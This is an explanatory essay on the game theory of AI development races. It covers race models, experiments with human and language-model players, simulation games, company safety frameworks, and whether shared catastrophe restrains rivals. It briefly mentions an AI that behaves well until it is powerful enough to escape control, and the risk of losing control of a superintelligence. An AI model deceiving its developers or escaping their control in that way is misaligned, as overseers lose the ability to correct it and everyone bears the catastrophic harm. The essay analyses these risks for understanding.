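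More teams usually mean more danger, because the runner-up is likely to be closer behind. With a µ of 2, the average gap between the best two teams falls from 0.67 to 0.33 when the number of teams rises from two to five. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, more teams mean less danger, because weak teams take the most risks and are less likely to win in a larger field. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

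These percentages show only whether each factor raises or lowers the risk. Nobody has measured µ or enmity for actual AI developers, and other plausible values would give almost any level of risk.

### Why knowing more about rivals can increase danger

The most surprising result in the table is that teams are safest when they do not know how capable they are. Each team must then choose one safety level for every situation it might be in. In many of those situations it is far ahead or far behind, so cutting precautions would add danger without changing who wins.

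A team that knows only its own capability is careful if it is strong, because it expects to win anyway, and skimps on safety if it is weak. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes rare as µ grows. When all capabilities are public, the winner skimps on safety whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong both are. At high µ, close finishes are more common than races in which every team is weak, so making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them secret. The last row of the table shows the opposite because weak teams are common at a µ of 1, and the frontrunner needs a smaller lead to be careful at an enmity of 0.5.

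In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers now know more because they can see the test scores of their rivals' released models.

The danger of publicity also depends on the strong assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a model of two states, in which a score advantage of *d* gives a chance of winning of 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with an advantage of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 percent when it is 6 and 98 percent when it is 20. Cutting precautions gains little when luck largely decides the race, so less decisive races are usually safer. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information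 only when *m* is above about 6.

They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides still published important results. By 1942, the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb, and they spent heavily and pressed on despite worries about safety. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which is enough to explain much of the change.

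Secrecy has dangers of its own. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that better information could have prevented a dangerous build-up. The example only partly supports this, because even after discovering its mistake, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

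Information can also help in a way these models leave out, because each team in them chooses once and cannot respond to the others. When firms can watch each other and stop in turn, as in the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), openness often makes restraint easier.

Sharing discoveries is different from revealing who is ahead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a case in which every AI company publishes its findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, so none has a reason to race, and they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and Gan notes that publishing also helps foreign rivals.

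### When safety does not slow a developer down

In the 2013 model, every precaution slows development. Some real precautions do too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. But an AI system that ignores its instructions or makes things up is also a worse product, so developers have commercial reasons to fix some safety problems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies able to verify their systems' work could gain a lasting advantage in a market full of cheap, unreliable output. It also warns that the ability to check AI grows more slowly than the amount of work AI does, so companies are tempted to release systems before they are reliable.

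A small change to the model shows how much this could help. Suppose the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow a team down. The laggard then gains nothing by going below 0.3, so a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 can choose a safety level of at least 0.5 without falling behind. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 50 percent. The remaining risk comes from omitting precautions that customers would not pay for, which may include those against an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control.

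### More than one danger and more than one chance

In the 2013 model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A trailing team's experiments may be just as dangerous, and Emery-Xu and colleagues let both competitors affect the outcome. Each then has less reason to be careful, because a careless rival could still cause a disaster. In the first row of the table, where nobody knows any team's capability, the risk is 50 percent. It rises to 75 percent if the winner's and the loser's precautions count equally.

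The race in the model also has a single finish line. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that military AI has none, because dangerous capabilities keep accumulating and rivals quickly copy them. If so, being first at any one stage is worth less, and enmity should be lower. But competitors would have to choose between safety and speed again at every stage, and a 5 percent risk at each of ten stages gives a combined risk of about 40 percent.

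States may also be able to wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to make a technology safer and can deploy it at any time. In this model, a smaller public lead sometimes makes the race safer, which never happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A laggard that is bitterly hostile to the leader and not far behind may deploy a technology it barely understands, because that is its best chance of winning. If it catches up, it can compete without taking such a large risk, and the danger to both states falls. When hostility is only moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win by taking that risk, it holds back until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous.

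Races for a singleton involve high enmity, so this result suggests that a capable follower may be most dangerous while it is still behind. A frontrunner that tries to be safe by extending its lead would have to extend it until the follower gives up.

Stafford and his co-authors also found that safety research can increase the risk of catastrophe. Suppose two states leave a weapon unused because it has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If researchers cut that chance to 10 percent, both states might deploy it, and the total risk would rise from zero to about 19 percent. Further safety improvements would then reduce the risk, since both states would already be using the weapon. If competitors are hostile enough to deploy even the dangerous version, safety research reduces risk from the start.

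### Companies, budgets and rules

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) looks at companies that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. It finds that when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. This agrees with most of the 2013 results on the number of teams.

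They also find that above a certain number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had taken part. Suppose ten equal companies race for a prize of 100, and there is a 40 percent chance that the race ends instead in a disaster that costs each of them 200. Each company expects to lose 74. If one drops out and the risk stays the same, it still faces the disaster but gives up its chance of the prize, so it expects to lose 80.

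Giving companies more resources can reduce the risk when there are few competitors, because companies spend some of the resources on safety, but it makes the race more dangerous when there are many.

A regulator could change the outcome more directly by setting a minimum safety level. If that level were 0.8 in the 2013 model, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 could choose complete safety without being overtaken, even at an enmity of 1, because the laggard could not legally go below the minimum. This works only if the rule binds the laggard. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, on 29 September 2026. No Chinese developer signed. Gan points out that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit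 on speed.

In Gan's model, limiting the speed of the race reduces risk far more than requiring companies to do more safety work. The model starts from a scenario in which three companies racing at full speed face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If each company had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 percent, but could otherwise race as before, the risk would fall to about 54 percent. A common limit on the computing power used to make AI more capable would cut it to about 4 percent, because safety research would have much longer to catch up. The 75 percent is an assumption, so the comparison between the policies is more useful than the figures.

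The companies in Gan's model compete for commercial leadership and don't seek to rule anyone. Even so, their competition for first place accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing in this scenario, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is only 25 percent. The rest arises because each company ignores the harm its speed could do to the others.

A single company can also try to slow the race by committing to caution. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match the slowdown, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every company.

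## Evidence that developers take more risks when they fear falling behind

These models all assume that competitors work out what serves them best and act on it. Real people may misjudge a race, copy a rival without much thought, or hold back for reasons the models don't include. There is little evidence about how people behave in races, and nearly all of it concerns ordinary prizes, such as a few pounds or a larger share of a market.

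### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play rival technology companies in pairs. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

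Each Unsafe choice also added to the risk of a setback, in which the winner would lose everything earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half the maximum. Losers faced no such risk and kept their small earnings from each round.

Under these rules, a tiny lead earns far more points than a tie. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who does the same ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright with 110.4 points. Even in the 90 percent group, that player has only a 10 percent chance of losing those points, so the average is about 99. Choosing Unsafe every round in that group would average only about 12.

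Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the results did not support them. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time (p = 1 after correction for multiple comparisons). They also expected a player's general taste for risk to matter, but this taste, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, did not significantly predict Unsafe choices (p = 0.15).

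The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from each of the other groups is barely significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.049) and not significant in regressions that account for two players in the same race influencing each other.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

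The claim in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after the registered tests had failed. They looked for what predicted an Unsafe choice in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. The table gives the results of three of their regressions. A positive number means an Unsafe choice is more likely.

| Predictor | Simple model | Model with interactions | Interactions, plus the player's first choice |
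|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 0.106 (p < 0.1) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |

The first row supports the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to the other. Its coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. In the models with interactions, the coefficient applies to a player who chose Safe in the previous round and has an average position in the race.

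The evidence about falling behind is weaker. Only the last model gives a significant result, and it is barely significant. It implies that being one step behind would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent. A Safe player falls one step behind an Unsafe rival in two rounds. In the simple model, leaders are instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

The difference arises because −0.296 applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. If a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, then in the same model, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, by 0.17 per step. This may be partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who choose it often anyway.

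Even the copying result depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play. In this regression, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), and the coefficient for being a step ahead is −0.286 (p = 0.064). Both point in the expected direction, but neither is significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers also caution against interpreting any of these figures as causal effects, because each choice depends on everything both players did earlier in the race.

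Copying can have lasting effects even if people do it only some of the time. Two players who repeat each other's last move will stay Safe until the race ends if both start with Safe, and will never switch to Safe if both start with Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han built a theoretical model around such strategies. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the model favours starting with Safe and then copying, but it favours more aggressive strategies when the risk is lower.

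This experiment did not test whether a greater prize makes people less careful, which is the most important question for a race to build a singleton. Every player had a rival and every race had the same prize, so we don't know whether players would have been more careful if they had been alone or if the runner-up had received almost as much as the winner. A setback also reduced only the earnings of the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model ruins everybody.

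Research on other contests fills part of this gap. According to the review by Fernández Domingos and Han, people in earlier experiments often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the contest was closer to winner-takes-all, although the results varied with the rules and with how players had done before. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found a similar pattern among professional weightlifters in *Interim rank, risk taking, and performance in dynamic tournaments* (2012). Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt, and a heavier weight is harder to lift but brings a better result if they succeed. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those far behind took less. This fits the patent-race models, in which a competitor that has fallen too far behind gives up.

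### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race with language models as the players in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 56 percent for people. Individual people differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model did.

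The models also responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which is consistent with a fear of falling behind. When the researchers told it to play an executive who liked taking risks, it instead chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. They suspect this happened because it tended to take the lead in runs where it often chose Unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position, and its choices depended mostly on the personality the researchers had assigned it.

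The models behind these results may not understand the game they are playing. Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, 685 test questions about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a round only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. A model that appears to take risks out of fear of falling behind may instead have miscalculated who is ahead.

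Irrelevant details also affected Qwen's choices. The researchers told several stories around the same game and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Some of the stories changed the model's choices when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe. Larger models might do better, but Pham and colleagues ran this full test of understanding only on Qwen. Their races are therefore weak evidence of how human developers would behave, and they show that a model's choices in a simulated AI race need checking before anyone treats them as strategy.

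### Role-playing an AI race

Role-playing exercises give people richer choices than Safe or Unsafe. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of a game called *Intelligence Rising*, held between 2020 and 2024. Usually, 8 to 12 players form teams that represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and large technology companies. In each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research between making AI more capable and making it safer. They may keep some actions secret. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI in the game, a dice roll typically helps decide whether the outcome is good.

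In the games, when all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. Those that tried to reach the most advanced AI near the end of the game either ignored safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. Then they hurriedly did the safety research they had skipped and encouraged others to do the same. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the frontrunner to stop it from finishing. Agreements to slow down or to build the AI jointly were rare, and usually at least one party secretly broke them.

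Racing also often failed to produce a single winner, because several teams completed the most advanced AI on the final turn. These teams had taken all the risks of racing without any of them gaining sole control. Each team rolled separately for its system's safety, and one unsafe system was enough to spoil the outcome for everyone.

How much this counts as evidence depends on how far the rules produced the behaviour. The game was designed so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that the companies raced. The findings also rest on the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, decided the results of the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and for most patterns they give words such as "often" instead of counts.

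The neglect of safety is more informative, because the rules allowed teams to start safety research sooner. Ignorance is also a poor explanation, since at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and many players came from groups with a particular interest in the risks of AI. However, losing a game does no real harm, so players may take risks with an imaginary world that they would not take with the real one.

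### The release of ChatGPT

*The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of Google DeepMind, reports that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in 2022 because it heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar chatbot. Before then, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models, and Anthropic had built its chatbot without releasing it.

Mallaby writes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" after consumers embraced ChatGPT. Five months later, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told him, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn."

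This is the pre-emption that Fudenberg and Tirole described, except that the threat was imaginary. Anthropic had held back, but OpenAI could not see this and so was not reassured. Like the American overestimate of Soviet missiles, the episode suggests that secrecy can speed up a race that better information would have slowed.

The case is weaker evidence of how much safety OpenAI gave up. A chatbot released a few months early is far less dangerous than an AI that could cause a catastrophe, and the more lasting effect was probably on competitors, who now had a successful product to catch up with. On this account, OpenAI feared that a competitor would launch first. A company that hurries for that reason would presumably hurry more if it thought the rival's product could bring world domination, but the ChatGPT release cannot show how much more.

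### What companies allow when a rival moves first

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Since 2025, several have described how a competitor's conduct might change those precautions.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company might lower its own requirements if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had built or released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

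The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it lets the least careful developer determine how far OpenAI's standards may fall. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the rival's system becomes more dangerous, because the risk OpenAI adds then looks smaller by comparison. If several companies reasoned this way, the small risks they each added could add up to a large one.

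Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The Decoder mentioned reports, from shortly before the new framework came out, that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. If accurate, these reports would be more direct evidence of corner-cutting than the clause, which only permits it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

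Anthropic went further in changing its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive, quoted by Semafor, explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

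Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits the company to delay for safety in two situations, both involving "highly capable" AI, roughly meaning AI that could replace the company's own researchers or that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
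- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a frontrunner in such a race can take the fewest precautions without losing its lead. Anthropic's policy similarly ties its firmest promise to having a clear lead, so the promise may seldom apply while competitors are only months apart. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it does not commit to doing so.

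Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is sound if rivals ignore the pause. If they respond to it, as they do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a credible promise to pause is a way to slow them down, and a company that drops the promise loses that influence. Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed its policy because of what it expected competitors to do, much as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT, though Anthropic did so openly and gave its reasons.

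Google DeepMind took a similar position earlier, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some precautions do much less good if only one developer takes them, and that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Semafor reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

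These policies are good evidence that developers think they can be careful only under certain conditions. But a company whose policy allows it to weaken its safeguards has not necessarily done so, and a modest promise it keeps may do more good than a strict one it would abandon under pressure.

### Restraint in the middle of a race

Some companies have accepted delays and extra computing requirements while their rivals were close behind. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. It paused some work and slowed the model's development, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for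 sharing AI models, as a second reason for new safeguards. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power required.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for the model and had released it by October, so the delay was short. Even so, the delay is a counterexample to the simplest version of the race argument, in which a company with close rivals cannot slow down at all.

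Moonshot's conduct is harder to reconcile with the 2013 model, because the company took a precaution while trying to catch up. When it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The new model was still far better at hacking than the previous Kimi model, which had scored only 33 percent. Its general ability also remained close to that of the best models, so Moonshot lost hardly any ground in the race.

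Customers' demand for reliable products also makes developers more cautious, but it does not fully explain what OpenAI and Moonshot did. Their measures mainly protect outsiders from people who would misuse the models, and a model that is worse at hacking is less useful to some customers, such as security researchers. Concern about the harm itself, or about blame, lawsuits and new regulation, is a more likely motive.

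In both cases, the company could measure the danger with existing tests and expect to be held responsible if its model did serious damage. The danger of losing control of a superintelligence is harder to demonstrate in advance, and a developer that expected the winner to rule the world would have far more to lose from a delay. A pause of a few weeks over hacking is encouraging, but a race for a singleton would be a much harder test of restraint.

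## Whether a danger shared by all competitors restrains them

If a developer lost control of a superintelligence, the catastrophe would harm the developer itself as well as its rivals and customers. Two recent game-theory papers reach different conclusions about whether this shared danger would slow competitors down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy AGI. Roussel and colleagues find that if the catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. The results differ mostly because the papers make different assumptions about the rival.

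### How the catastrophe cancels out

In Tan's model, two states can deploy an AGI, and the first to do so is the leader. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises the longer the states spend on safety research. A safe AGI is worth *G*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. The leader also pays a deployment cost *I*. An unsafe AGI costs each state *D*. On average:

- leading yields π(1 − *S*)*G* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*;
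- following yields π*SG* − (1 − π)*D*.

Both lines contain the expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, so it drops out when a state compares them, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. Leading is better whenever *G* is above *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however large *D* is.

Suppose an AGI is 85 percent likely to be safe, deploying it lowers a state's payoff by 10, a catastrophe lowers every state's payoff by 200, and second place is worth nothing. If a safe AGI is worth 40, the leader's expected payoff from deploying is −6 (an average gain of 34, minus 10 for deployment and 30 for the risk of catastrophe). A state that lets its rival deploy can expect −30. A state would therefore rather deploy than let its rival do so, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region".

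| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Leading beats following if safe AGI is worth more than | Leading beats no deployment if it is worth more than | The two states together gain if it is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.8 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| 400 | 11.8 | 82.4 | 152.9 |

In the first row, the suicide region runs from 11.8 to 47.1. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe extends it to 82.4, so states deploy at an expected loss in more situations when the catastrophe is worse. The values in the last column are higher still because a state that counts only its own losses ignores the harm to its rival.

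Nuclear deterrence works differently. A state that refrains from a first strike usually survives, so only the attacker has to weigh the risk of retaliation. With the same numbers, doubling the harm from retaliation would raise the prize needed to justify a strike from 47.1 to 82.4. Hunter Ash, quoted in the blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, similarly argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas people who fear AGI see building it and "firing" it as the same action.

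A penalty that fell only on the leader would not cancel out. Tan proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. To make the leader as careful as the two states together would want, the penalty would have to be twice *D*, the cost of global ruin. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, and that a state might accept even a large forfeit in exchange for total dominance.

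The result also depends on how much the follower gets. When second place is worthless, any shared cost creates a suicide region. In the first row of the table, giving the follower 20 percent raises the region to between 19.6 and 58.8, and giving it 43 percent or more eliminates the region, which is why Tan recommends sharing the prize. If the catastrophe costs 400, eliminating the region takes 46 percent, so a modest consolation prize is not enough when the danger is great.

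### What happens if neither state deploys

Both states could also choose not to deploy, which the comparison of leading with following leaves out. In the example with an AGI worth 40, each would then get 0. A state that expects its rival to wait should also wait, because deploying would give it −6. Within the suicide region, mutual restraint and mutual deployment are both stable, so the game is a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argue.

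Tan rules out mutual restraint by assuming that the race is already under way and that the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice". The model therefore shows that the size of a catastrophe cannot deter a state that is sure its rival will deploy, but not that two states in the suicide region must race.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) obtain both results from one simple game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and if either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm *c*. Suppose developing AGI first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80 percent chance of being first. The table gives the payoff to the country that chooses the row.

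| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 60 | 36 − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | 84 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If the rival stays at the baseline pace, accelerating is better only when *c* is below 24. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a trust dilemma above it. If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 24 whatever *c* is, which is Tan's cancellation effect again. In general, the threshold is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second and *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates.

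Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds, in which the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. Each country can threaten to accelerate for good if the other accelerates. Suppose *c* is 10, which would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma. In each round before AGI, both countries earn 5 if they keep to the baseline and 3 if they both accelerate, while a lone accelerator earns 8. The threat is enough to keep both at the baseline if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 50 percent. The threat deters a country less when it expects the race to end soon, so restraint is hardest near the finish, the situation Tan models.

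*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding existential risks that build up over time to this game could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues let two states choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to maximise safety. Four variables determine the result:

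- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead, with 0 meaning that the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where coming second is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, measures the harm of a catastrophe against a safe win, which is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can override ability. When it is close to 0, the slightest advantage guarantees victory.

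In this model, a pause only delays the contest, because one of the states still wins in the end. A paused state runs no risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a racing state moves faster but accepts a 15 percent risk.

These variables produce four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. In Trust, they can settle into both pausing or both racing. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

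For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds:

| Uncertainty σ | Winner's advantage *W* | Pausing is best against a pausing rival if *C* exceeds | Pausing is best against a racing rival if *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 1 | 2.33 | No value is high enough |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

When σ is 0.1 and *W* is 1, the states are in Preemption if *C* is below 1.59, in Trust if it is between 1.59 and 8.86, and in Safe Harmony if it is higher. If one state has a lead of 0.2, the Trust range disappears. Both states race if *C* is below 1.35, only the trailing state races if it is between 1.35 and 3.56, and both pause if it is higher.

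Pausing can be the best reply even to a racing rival because luck sometimes lets the paused state win. When σ is 0.1, a paused state beats an equally capable racing one 18 percent of the time, and its victory is safe. Pausing therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent, and if *C* is large enough, that reduction is worth more than the lost chances of winning. As σ approaches 0, the paused state's chance of winning falls to 0, so pausing no longer reduces the risk, and the catastrophe cancels out of the choice between racing and pausing, as in Tan's model.

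The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, and an earlier survey put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent. Those figures cover advanced AI in general, not the danger a race would add. It is also optimistic to assume that a pause removes all the danger. With σ near 0 and *W* at 1, a pause that left a 5 percent risk would raise the first threshold from 2.33 to 3.75.

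### An illustration: pause or race

A simplified game shows how close the two results are. Two equal states each choose to pause or race. A safe win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A lone racer always wins, and two states that make the same choice have even odds of winning. The table gives the payoff to the state that chooses the row.

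| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| **Race** | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival pauses, racing is better than pausing only if *C* is below 2.33, meaning that the gap between losing and a catastrophe is less than 2.33 times the gap between winning and losing. If the rival races, racing is better by 0.425 whatever the value of *C*, because the payoffs for racing and pausing both include the same −0.15*C*.

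Changing the assumptions moves these thresholds:

| Version | Pause against a pausing rival if *C* exceeds | Pause against a racing rival if *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.33 | No value is high enough |
| A second racer raises the risk to 20% | 2.33 | 8 |
| A second racer raises the risk to 30% | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Losing is worth 0.3 | 1.33 | No value is high enough |

In the third version, if the rival races, racing yields 0.35 − 0.3*C*, while pausing still yields −0.15*C*. Once *C* exceeds 2.33, pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does, so a state no longer needs to trust its rival to pause.

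Whether a shared danger restrains a competitor depends on its beliefs about whether its rival will race regardless, whether its own racing adds to the danger, and how bad losing would be.

### Whether the rival will race regardless

In the original version of the game, a state that is certain its rival will race should race too. But if the rival might pause, racing might create a danger that would otherwise not exist, so even a little doubt can make pausing the better choice if the catastrophe is bad enough. When *C* is 5, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 52 percent likely to pause. That threshold falls to 27 percent when *C* is 10 and to 3 percent when *C* is 100. Tan's conclusion that even an enormous catastrophe makes no difference therefore holds only if each state is nearly certain that its rival will race.

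A company may also stop once it sees its rival stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or stop at any time and can see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable company's AI gets ahead of that research. If one company stops, the other takes the lead, and its choices alone determine the danger. When the danger is high enough, the new leader also has reason to stop until safety research or its rival catches up.

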